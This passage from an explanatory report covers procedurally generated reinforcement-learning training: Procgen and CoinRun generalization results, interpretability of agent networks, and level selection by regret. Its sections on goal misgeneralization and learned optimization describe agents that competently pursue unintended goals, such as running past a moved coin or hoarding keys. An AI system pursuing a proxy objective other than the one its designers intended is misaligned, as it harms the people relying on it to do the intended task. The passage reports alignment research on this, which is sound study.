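# Open-ended procedurally generated training and the emergence of generalist agents

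## What procedural training is and what is disputed

Procedurally generated training is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. An algorithm uses random seeds or parameters to generate the levels, games or worlds in which the system practices, which human designers would otherwise make by hand. Since 2018, researchers have scaled the method from thousands of generated levels to billions of generated games.

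Procedural training was originally meant to prevent memorization. An agent that trains on the same few levels can score well by memorizing them, but it then fails on new ones. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents trained on older video-game benchmarks were learning a skill or roughly memorizing particular sequences of moves. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, still counts poor transfer to slightly altered settings among the field's main obstacles. Agents that train on enough variety do handle new levels, and some handle new rules, but researchers disagree about what happens inside the network when they do.

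### Agents, rewards and memory

Reinforcement learning involves an agent and an environment that act on each other in turns. As Murphy (2024) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning*, the environment sends the agent an observation, such as the picture on a game screen. The agent uses it to update an internal state, and a function called the policy turns that state into an action. The action changes the environment, which sends back a new observation. Along the way the agent collects rewards, numbers that measure how well it is doing. One run from start to finish, for instance one attempt at a maze, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in it, often with later rewards counting for less:

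return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. In the systems covered here, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights, the numerical parameters that determine what the network outputs for a given input. The agent learns only from the reward, without being shown the right action.

An observation often shows only part of the situation, which is called partial observability. A mouse that sees only the squares around it cannot tell apart two junctions that look the same. To distinguish them, the policy needs memory. A recurrent network provides it by carrying numbers forward from step to step, and a transformer by taking the record of past steps as input. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets the policy depend on the whole history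 of the episode, not just the latest observation. Without memory, an agent with fixed weights cannot learn from its mistakes.

### From a seed to a maze

Procgen, the suite of 16 arcade-style games that Cobbe and colleagues built at OpenAI, includes a game called Maze in which a mouse must reach a single piece of cheese. The layouts range from 3×3 to 25×25 and are generated with Kruskal's algorithm. The algorithm starts with a grid in which walls separate every cell from its neighbors. It goes through the walls in random order and removes each one only if no path yet connects the cells on its two sides. At the end, exactly one path joins any two cells.

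The random order comes from a number generator whose starting value, the seed, fixes every later choice. Seed 7 always gives the same maze, and seed 8 gives a different one. A researcher can therefore train an agent on, say, seeds 0 to 499 and test it on seeds it has not practiced on, confident that the test mazes follow the same rules.

This report distinguishes between levels, tasks and environments. A level is one generated instance, such as a single maze layout. A task is a level plus the goal and any special rules or other players the agent faces in it, so the same maze could be used for both "reach the cheese" and "visit every corner". An environment is a rule set with its own observations, actions and dynamics, and it can produce many levels or tasks. Maze is one of the sixteen environments in Procgen. Researchers use these terms loosely, and headline figures for "environments" are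 hard to compare because they may refer to seeds, tasks or rule sets.

The usual measure of memorization is the generalization gap, the agent's average return on its training levels minus its average return on unseen levels. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to the average return on unseen levels, because an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both sets and so has a gap of zero.

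### Three kinds of success on a new task

An agent can succeed on an unseen task at the first attempt, without further training (zero-shot generalization). It can also improve over repeated attempts using its memory, while its weights stay fixed (in-context adaptation). Researchers can also resume training on the new task, which changes the weights (fine-tuning).

A toy case from Biedenkapp shows why the difference is more than one of degree. An agent can press one of two buttons, 0 or 1. A hidden number, also 0 or 1, stays fixed for the whole task, and the agent cannot observe it. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its button differs from the hidden number and 0 otherwise. No policy can average more than ½ across tasks on the first press. Biedenkapp uses the case to show how an agent fails when it cannot see which variant of a task it faces. If the agent has memory and can press repeatedly,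 however, the first reward reveals the hidden number, and the agent can earn the full point on every later press. Over n presses it can average a total of n − ½, compared with n/2 for an agent without memory. Fine-tuning would also solve the task, but by changing the weights.

Each kind of success requires something different of the network. Fine-tuning requires little more than weights that make a good starting point, because a learning algorithm outside the network then adjusts them to the new task. Zero-shot generalization requires weights that already contain whatever the new task calls for, or at least a way to work it out during the task. In-context adaptation requires the network to try things, keep a record of what happened and act on that record without any change to its weights.

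The first two can overlap. Kirk and colleagues count an agent's adjustments within a single episode as zero-shot because their test allows only one episode. An agent that fails twice and then succeeds within one long episode has therefore passed a zero-shot test by adapting. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting a score for each attempt, as *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) does for an agent called AdA, whose score rose over repeated attempts and by the eighth was close to that of a fine-tuned version.

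It is unclear what in-context adaptation consists of. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the leading hypothesis is that the trained network runs its own reinforcement learning algorithm as it processes its history. For early systems, which did well only on tasks close to their training tasks, the survey mentions a simpler possibility: the network uses its first attempts to identify the most similar training task, then acts as if it were facing that task. Either process would produce a rising score, and their results would differ only on tasks unlike anything in training. Moeini and colleagues treat the better generalization of recent systems as an open problem.

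### Three explanations of the same score

An agent might do well on thousands of unseen levels because it has learned many overlapping heuristics. A heuristic here is a learned rule that maps a kind of situation to an action without comparing predicted futures, such as "at a junction, take the branch that points toward the cheese" or "leave a dead end the way you came in". Such rules can work in a new maze if its junctions are all of familiar kinds. Another explanation is that the network has learned a procedure for updating on experience, which is the in-context adaptation described above.

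The remaining explanation is internal planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for it: the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They dropped an older requirement that the agent contain an explicit world model, a component built to predict what the environment will do next, because these networks have none. In this report, internal planning means that the network itself computes and compares the predicted results of possible courses of action while deciding what to do. This definition makes the comparison explicit, so looking ahead without comparing options does not fully meet it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that a chess network represents future moves along one line of play,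 but did not test whether it compares several lines, which the paper calls search.

A simple maze illustrates the three explanations. A few extra walls have been removed, so more than one route leads to the cheese. The cheese is to the east, 12 steps along a straight corridor. A northern passage also heads east but reaches a dead end. A southern passage starts west, away from the cheese, then loops round to it in 20 steps. The mouse sees the whole maze. After practice on this layout, all three kinds of agent take the corridor and earn identical returns.

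Now a wall closes the corridor halfway along. The agent with heuristics heads for the cheese, meets the wall, turns back and tries the northern passage, because that one points the right way too. It may reach the southern passage in the end, but on its next attempt it makes the same tour again. The adapting agent may do just as badly at first. Its memory then holds a record of both failures, and after an attempt or two it goes south directly. The planning agent goes south the first time, in 20 steps, since every predicted path through the corridor ends at the wall. (If the mouse could see only the squares around it, the planner too would have to walk up to the wall before discovering it.)

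de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, ran an experiment much like this one with rats, people and simulated agents. Their maze was a 10×10 grid of removable sections, and they blocked the direct way to a hidden goal in 25 successive layouts, with ten trials on each. Simulated agents that stored only the value of each action in each place hung about near the old route and often failed when the new one led away from the goal. Agents that searched over routes with a map generally chose better paths, though they blundered early on, while the map was out of date. A third type stored predictions of which places tend to follow which. These agents began with the same errors as the map-less ones and were avoiding dead ends within a few trials.

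The parallel with the three mice is imperfect because all the simulated agents kept updating their stored values during the test, which a network with fixed weights cannot do. Still, the third type of agent best fit the behavior in 70% of human trials and 60% of rat trials, ahead of the agents that planned, so competent detours evidently do not require a full search over routes. Optimal ones may require more. *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (2017), which revisited the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments of the 1940s, concluded that optimal replanning requires a learned model of the environment.

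### Why behavior alone does not settle it

Blocking a route tests for planning better than an average score does, but an agent can pass the test without planning. If blocked corridors were common in training, it may have learned a rule for them. *HRM-Agent* (2025) reports a network that learned to reach goals in mazes with changing obstacles. It infers that the network plans, since simple heuristics would not reach the goals quickly. That argument rules out simple heuristics, but not a large set of heuristics for slightly different situations, which long practice in varied mazes might be expected to produce.

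Failure is also ambiguous evidence about whether a network has learned an accurate model of its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes networks trained to produce taxi routes through Manhattan. The most robust of them succeeded on 99% of rides without interference. When each of its moves had a 75% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn, it succeeded on 74%. When the replacement was instead the legal turn it ranked lowest, it succeeded on 51%. The paper took this fragility as a sign of a faulty internal map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) then examined the inside of the same network and found an accurate map. The researchers could identify 99.6% of the city's intersections from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. Repeated detours had pushed the network into situations that almost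 never occurred in training, where its signal for the taxi's current position grew weak and the overlapping codes for other intersections interfered with it. When the researchers strengthened the signal, most of the illegal turns became less likely.

A network can have an accurate map and still not plan. Beckmann and colleagues trace the network's choice of turns to two mechanisms, one favoring turns that are legal at the current intersection and one favoring turns that point toward the destination. Under the definitions used here, this looks more like applying a heuristic to a map than comparing routes.

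Planning and heuristics in the same network can also favor different actions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied the chess network in which earlier work had found look-ahead. In 8,648 puzzle positions, its middle layers arrived at the winning move and its later layers replaced it, typically with a quieter one. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but a learned preference for safe play overrode it. Someone who saw only the moves would have concluded that the network failed to look ahead. Steering the network against that preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

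For this reason Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its behavior, as a system that searches through plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Some theorists expect varied training environments to favor such learned search. If they are right, a network could competently pursue the wrong objective. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red later navigates skillfully to red things that are not doors. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed something similar in a modified version of Procgen's Maze. A mouse that had always found the cheese in the upper right corner kept running there after the cheese had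 moved. A set of heuristics could explain this behavior as well as an internal search could.

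## CoinRun and Procgen: how many levels are needed

If an agent has memorized its training levels, training it on more levels should narrow the generalization gap. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a platform game called CoinRun to measure how fast the gap narrows, and reported the results in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with hazards in between. The coin is the only reward. Touching a hazard or reaching 1,000 steps ends the episode. The generator draws a difficulty from 1 to 3 for each level, which influences the number, length and height of its sections and how often obstacles appear.

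### Nine training sets

The researchers trained eight agents, each on a set of between 100 and 16,000 levels. A ninth agent drew its levels from about four billion seeds, so nearly every episode was new to it. All nine trained for 256 million steps and then played unseen levels with their weights fixed. The team ran the whole experiment five times, with fresh training sets, for each of two image-processing networks, the three-layer Nature-CNN and the 15-layer IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

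| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of the unseen ones. With 4,000, the gap between training and unseen levels was still 12 percentage points for the small network but only 2 for the deeper one. The deeper network also did better on unseen levels after training on 2,000 levels than the small one did after 16,000, so the number of levels an agent needs depends on its network as well as on the game. An even larger network did better still, but further increases in size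 brought smaller gains.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. On a set of 500 levels, they penalized large weights, switched off random units during training (dropout), rescaled the network's internal signals (batch normalization) and covered random patches of the image with random colors. Each technique raised the score on unseen levels. Combining three of them added little, which suggested to the researchers that the techniques address similar causes of overfitting. Making the agent's behavior more random helped more than any of these. The team did this by either replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or rewarding it for keeping its choices unpredictable. They expected the benefit to vary between games, and cited earlier maze experiments in which similar measures often failed to prevent memorization.

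A maze game called RandomMazes needed far more levels than CoinRun. The agent sees only the 9×9 patch of cells around it, so the researchers gave the deeper network a recurrent memory. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap fell below two percentage points somewhere between 32,000 and 64,000 training mazes, compared with about 4,000 levels in CoinRun.

### Sixteen games on one scale

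Procgen was meant to support more general conclusions than two or three games could. CoinRun became the first of its 16 games. In others, the player steals a gem from behind colored locks (Heist), digs for diamonds under falling boulders (Miner), crosses traffic and a river (Leaper), or eats smaller fish while avoiding larger ones (BigFish). In every game, the agent observes a 64×64 color image and chooses from the same 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. The generator controls the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear.

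To test generalization, Cobbe and colleagues train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on the full range the generator can produce, of which the training levels are a negligible share. In the hard setting, they recommend training on 500 levels for 200 million steps. The easy setting, meant for researchers with less computing power, uses 200 levels and 25 million steps.

Because the games pay out on different scales, the benchmark converts each raw average return R into a normalized return:

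normalized return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_max is the best achievable return or an estimate of it. R_min is the return of an agent trained with its observations blanked out. In CoinRun, R_max is 10 and R_min is 5. The coin is worth 10, so an agent that collects it in eight levels out of ten has an average return of 8 and a normalized return of (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6. The blind agent collects the coin in half the levels, so its normalized return is 0.

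### From 100 to 100,000 levels

In the main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents in each game on sets of 100 to 100,000 hard levels, for 200 million steps. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that plays with the current policy, compares each action's outcome with what the network had expected, and makes the better actions more likely. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A its advantage, meaning how much better than expected it turned out. PPO adjusts the weights to increase the average of

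min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated limits and ε was 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further gains nothing in that update, so the policy changes in small steps.

In almost every game, agents strongly overfitted to small sets of training levels, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Training on the recommended 500 levels still left a large gap in most games. Where the gap was small, this was sometimes only because the agent played badly on both training and test levels.

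More surprisingly, scores on the training levels often rose once the set grew past a certain size. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labeled examples, a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Both tendencies appeared in the 2018 paper's results for CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with coins scattered over many platforms. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on unseen ones. With 1,600 training levels, the training score fell to 10.4 and the unseen score rose to 8.9. With 409,600, both were about 15.2.

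Both papers attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. The levels in a large set vary in difficulty, so an agent that rarely scores on the hard ones can still earn rewards on the easy ones. If what it learns there carries over, it begins to succeed on harder levels and can learn from those rewards too. The curriculum is implicit because the levels come up at random throughout training, whereas level replay, covered in the section on regret, selects them deliberately. A small set may lack levels of intermediate difficulty, and memorizing is then the easier way to score.

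An experiment with single levels gives this account some support. For eight of the games, the Procgen team picked one difficult level on which random play would almost never reach a reward. PPO agents trained only on that level still had an average return of zero after 200 million steps, although the same algorithm makes progress in these games when the levels vary. This evidence is limited because the team chose those levels for their difficulty. A more direct test, which neither paper ran, would hold the number of levels constant and change the mix of easy and hard ones.

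### A fixed order of levels

Older video-game benchmarks present the same levels in the same order every time. To imitate this, Cobbe and colleagues started every training episode on the same first level, moved the agent to the next level when it succeeded, and ended the episode when it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels but learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. The researchers discovered this when they put the levels in random order, because the agents had seemed to improve steadily during training.

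However, the agents rarely got past the twentieth level, so they had practiced on about 20 levels at most. Their failure may have come as much from that small number as from the fixed order. The training scores alone would not have revealed the failure.

### Larger networks and other algorithms

The Procgen team found that larger networks learned faster and scored higher on unseen levels, though one might expect them to memorize more and generalize less. The team compared Nature-CNN with three versions of IMPALA-CNN, which had one, two and four times the usual number of channels (the parallel image filters in each layer). Quadrupling the channels multiplies the number of weights by about 16. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to learn, although it had solved 90% of levels in the original CoinRun. The Procgen version of CoinRun is harder because it no longer paints the character's speed into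 the image.

The choice of algorithm had a less consistent effect. Rainbow, which learns to estimate the value of each action, clearly beat PPO in several games but did poorly in others.

### Whether the gap has closed since

Most later work uses the easy setting with 200 levels. The usual summary score is the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all normalized scores so that a few extreme runs don't dominate. The agents below are model-free, meaning they have no built-in component for predicting the game. A later section covers agents that plan.

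Much of the recent improvement has come from the network's design. The standard IMPALA-CNN turns its final image features into one long list of numbers. In a version with doubled channels, the layer that takes this list as input holds 73% of the weights. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) instead averages each feature over the whole image. This discards much of the information about where things are on the screen, so the agent's choices depend less on absolute position. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest standard one, with 35% fewer weights. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) also reports better generalization from a network that learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of the game state.

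Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, then gave the averaging network sharper images. At 112×112 pixels, its widest version scored 0.674 on unseen levels, compared with 0.527 for the best standard network. Training scores were about 0.9 in most configurations. With 200 training levels, the widest averaging network's gap between training and unseen levels fell from about 0.3 at the lowest resolution tested to 0.23, which is still substantial. A gap also remained in the hard setting, where the paper gives the number of training levels as 500 in one place and 1,000 in another.

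*Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) had already reported a slightly higher score, 0.70 on unseen levels, using VSOP, an algorithm that explores more systematically than PPO. Jesson and Jiang gave the network the last 16 frames instead of one, had it process them as a video, and doubled its channels. These changes raised the score from 0.43 to 0.70. The two results are hard to rank because they were measured differently. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that the code released with the 2024 paper reports a running average collected during training, when the policy is still changing, whereas the 2026 score comes from 2,500 separate test episodes.

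Keshari also shows that the gap between training and unseen scores is hard to interpret without a comparison to random play. In Heist, where a level pays 10 or nothing, PPO agents trained on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on those levels and 3.00 on unseen ones. Choosing actions at random earned 3.15 on the same unseen levels, so whatever skill the agents appeared to have was specific to the training set. A shorter run of 8 million steps had produced 4.42 and 2.88, so the longer run, which also used more parallel copies of the game, raised the training score but barely changed the unseen one. A small gap can also accompany poor play. In CoinRun, the gap after 8 million steps was just 0.02, but the agents averaged only 5.72 on unseen levels, a normalized return of 0.14.

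The way an agent picks its actions can change the conclusion drawn from a test. A policy assigns a probability to each action, and a tester can either sample from those probabilities or always choose the most likely action. In Miner, Keshari's trained agents averaged 5.93 on unseen levels with the first method and 0.60 with the second, while random play earned 1.17. These agents had less training than is standard and an unusual configuration, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current methods, but the same problem of interpretation applies to stronger agents.

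### What the games leave untested

A set of Procgen results covers up to 16 separate agents, each trained on one game. An unseen level has a new layout but familiar rules, so even a perfect score would not measure an agent's ability to learn a new game. The designers also chose games that mostly reward recognizing the important objects and reacting with the right movements. Heist and Maze involve finding a route, but the average score combines them with games about shooting and dodging.

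Memory hardly matters in the standard games. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents performed about equally well with and without a recurrent memory, as the design intended, and they supply variants of some games for testing memory. Jesson and Jiang's gains from extra frames suggest that a little history can help, but they also changed how the network processes the frames, and the same changes did not help PPO. Sixteen frames also cover only the recent past, not earlier attempts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) test in-context adaptation on Procgen in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They report higher and steadier returns than earlier methods of the same kind, but over repeated attempts rather than the first attempt, which is where the gap above was measured.

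Success on unseen levels also does not show what an agent is trying to reach. An agent that seeks CoinRun's coin and one that just runs to the right can earn the same score, as with the mouse and the cheese in the upper right corner.

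## What CoinRun agents learned to see and pursue

In standard CoinRun levels, the coin is always to the right, so an agent that reaches it may be pursuing the coin or just running right. To find out which, researchers have traced which objects on the screen influence the network's outputs, and have tested agents with the coin moved elsewhere.

### Which objects influence the network

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) analyzed a CoinRun agent that had trained for about two billion steps and failed about one level in 200. Its network has no memory. It passes a single image through five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and outputs a policy and a value estimate, which is the expected reward that PPO compares with each outcome. Since the coin is the only reward, this estimate is the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

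To learn which objects raise or lower this estimate, the researchers looked for features in the third layer, meaning combinations of channels that tend to be active together. They ran a few thousand game images through the network and recorded the layer's activity in a matrix A, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. A technique called non-negative matrix factorization then approximates A by the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

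A ≈ WH

Each row of H is a feature, and W gives its strength at every position. The researchers labeled the features by hand after looking at the image patches where each was strongest. One responded to coins, and others to buzzsaws, the ends of platforms or moving enemies. Another technique, attribution, approximates how much each feature at each position raised or lowered the value estimate.

This explained some odd moments in play. In one, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the agent misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

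Labels like these can reflect what researchers hope to find, so the team tested them by editing the network's weights to blind the agent to one kind of hazard. When the agent was blinded to buzzsaws, the share of levels it lost to them rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other hazards barely changed. Blinding it to enemies moving left raised losses to them from 0.16% to 4.69%. This edit also raised losses to enemies moving right from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

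The blindness was only partial. When the researchers left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edited network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis had missed.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features mainly in that one layer, where the network represents objects, and only after training on many game levels. CoinRun's generator varies the arrangement of objects, while the game's visual patterns and rules stay much the same. These observations led them to the diversity hypothesis: a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training varies enough at that level.

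The reasoning behind "only if" is that a network that sees little variety can memorize instead. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly, as if the network had memorized the number of steps left, and the features focused on irrelevant background objects. The "if" half is looser, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

To test the hypothesis, the team trained two networks at each of seven training set sizes. Two researchers then judged eight features per network without being told how many levels the network had trained on. The table shows averages over the two networks at each size and, for the features, over the two researchers' judgments.

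| Training levels | Unseen levels solved | Features judged interpretable | Range across networks and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Interpretability rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training levels, but the judgments were subjective. For one of the 100-level networks, one judge put interpretability at 52.5% and the other at 8.75%. The researchers acknowledge that the judges could partly guess the number of levels from how smooth the value estimate looked, and that they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear, which introduces selection bias. They call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

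Another of their results suggests that the hypothesis needs refining. They tried to generate images that would strongly activate particular neurons, a method that works well on networks trained with photographs, but got only clouds of color. Retraining the agent with randomly generated artwork did not help. They suspect that simple visual shortcuts still suffice because CoinRun requires so little visual skill. If so, extra variety changes what a network learns only when the network must account for that variety to solve the task.

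### Moving the coin

A network can detect coins, and its value estimate can rise when it does, without the coin being its goal. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) tested whether an agent pursues the coin in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the 2022 paper with the mouse that kept running to the upper right corner. They trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, then placed the coin at random, reachable positions in new levels. The agent still dodged obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The 2022 version calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new setting the agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

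The team also tested Hilton and colleagues' published network in the altered levels, and it ignored the coin too. The comparison is imperfect because those levels lacked the painted speed signals the network had trained with.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible to their own agent and found that its average reward hardly changed,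 so it was evidently not steering toward the coin.

Koch and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin at a random position in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the training levels. The higher this percentage, the less often the agents ran to the end of the level without the coin. At 2%, this failure was about a third as common as at 0%, although agents died or got stuck more often. Shah and colleagues instead changed where the coin could appear. They trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and it then collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

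### Why 100,000 layouts were not enough

A few levels with the coin away from the end matter so much because the other levels reward seeking the coin and seeking the end equally. Suppose an agent trains on 100,000 layouts, survives all of them, and always finds the coin at the end. It earns 10 points per level whichever of the two it seeks. The rewards therefore contain no information about which one is the goal, and a billion more layouts of this kind would add none.

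Moving the coin in 2% of the layouts changes 2,000 levels. If an agent that runs to the end still hits the coin by accident in 55% of them, about as often as Armstrong and colleagues' script did, it misses 900 coins and earns 9,000 points less than an agent that seeks the coin. The difference averages only 0.09 points over all 100,000 levels, but it always favors seeking the coin, and the other 98,000 levels do not offset it.

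The kind of variation in the training levels therefore matters more than the number of levels. Shah and colleagues' generator could produce about 100 million training levels, but the coin was always at the end, and their agent still learned to run there. Thousands of layouts can close the generalization gap, as they did in most of Procgen, without determining which goal the agent pursues. An agent may even need that many layouts to pursue the wrong goal competently because, as Koch and colleagues point out, one that has only memorized its levels flounders in a new setting.

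When two goals earn the same rewards in training, which one the agent learns depends on how easily its network and training algorithm can pick up each. Koch and colleagues suggest that CoinRun agents learn to run right because it is such a simple rule for choosing actions. An agent can also learn a wrong goal that matches the reward only loosely. In a game they adapted from Heist, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

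The remedy in both cases is to include training levels where the candidate goals require different behavior, but a designer has to know, or find out, which levels those are. Training that selects levels by regret can make these rare levels more frequent, and it reduced the failure in some maze experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

### More than one goal in the same network

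The CoinRun agent may not have a single real goal. In the 2022 version of their study, Koch and colleagues compared the agent's value estimates for images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Hilton and colleagues had found that coins did raise the estimate, but they used a different network, game version and method, and looked only at coins in the usual place.

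The team then made the end wall passable. The value estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin normally lies, so an agent acting on that estimate would have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got that far. Training had led the policy to favor moving right and the value estimate to be high at the wall, although both were parts of one network trained on one reward.

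The behavior of the mouse that ran to the corner is also more complicated. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network from the same project that had been trained with the cheese always in the 5×5 block of squares at the upper right. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork between the cheese and the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of them. A statistical model using three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", which leaves a good deal of the mouse's behavior unexplained. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze influences which one it pursues.

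The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers had accounted for the number of steps. If the mouse were comparing routes, only the number of steps should matter, since cheese just behind a wall may be many steps away. The effect looks more like a heuristic triggered by nearby cheese than like planning.

The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity of these channels with activity recorded in other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activation values was often enough to send the mouse toward a location they chose. Moving the cheese itself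 worked better, so the network must also encode its position in ways they had not found.

### Later tests in mazes and Heist

Newer studies support the general picture but revise some details. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a fixed shape and color, with a new maze in every episode. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. At test time each agent faced pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. Brown and Young gave every object a score s for each agent and modeled the probability that the agent prefers object A to object B as

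P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The model's scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs, and it correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the rest. Training had not required the agent's preferences to be this consistent. The preferences also depended on the order of training, and features of the first object often still influenced the agent after it had learned to reach the second.

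Shape usually mattered more than color to these agents. Koch and colleagues had found the opposite in an earlier experiment, where an agent trained to reach a yellow gem chose a yellow star over a red gem. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of that experiment and traced the preference to how the agents had learned to detect the goal object. Such agents therefore do not always prefer color over shape.

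A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarized in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, extended the cheese analysis to Heist, where the player must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before reaching the gem. The agent trained on unlimited levels, but the order never varied. In a test maze without locks, it still went for the blue key first 93% of the time, though it could have gone straight to the gem. The same channels responded to every key and to the gem, at different strengths, unlike the dedicated channels found for the cheese. Adding a constant to all the activations in one layer made the agent go for the green key first in 94% of trials. Most of these results come from a single snapshot of one small network, so they may not hold for larger ones.

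Experiments like the one with the blue key reveal little about planning, because the agent's detour could come from either a fixed habit of heading for blue things or a search for the best route to an unintended goal. The thesis decoded the current target from one layer's activity with 99.3% accuracy, and the direction of the next move from a later layer's activity with 67.3% accuracy. Neither result shows whether the network compared several routes before moving.

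## Choosing training levels by regret

Random sampling rarely produces uncommon levels, even if an agent needs them most, such as CoinRun levels with the coin away from the end. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed that an algorithm should choose the levels instead. The developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and the algorithm keeps adjusting them to suit the current agent. The usual baseline is domain randomization, which samples the parameters at random, regardless of what the agent can learn from.

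### Why regret rules out impossible levels

Let θ be one setting of the parameters, which fixes one level, and let V(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π on that level. The regret of the policy there is

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

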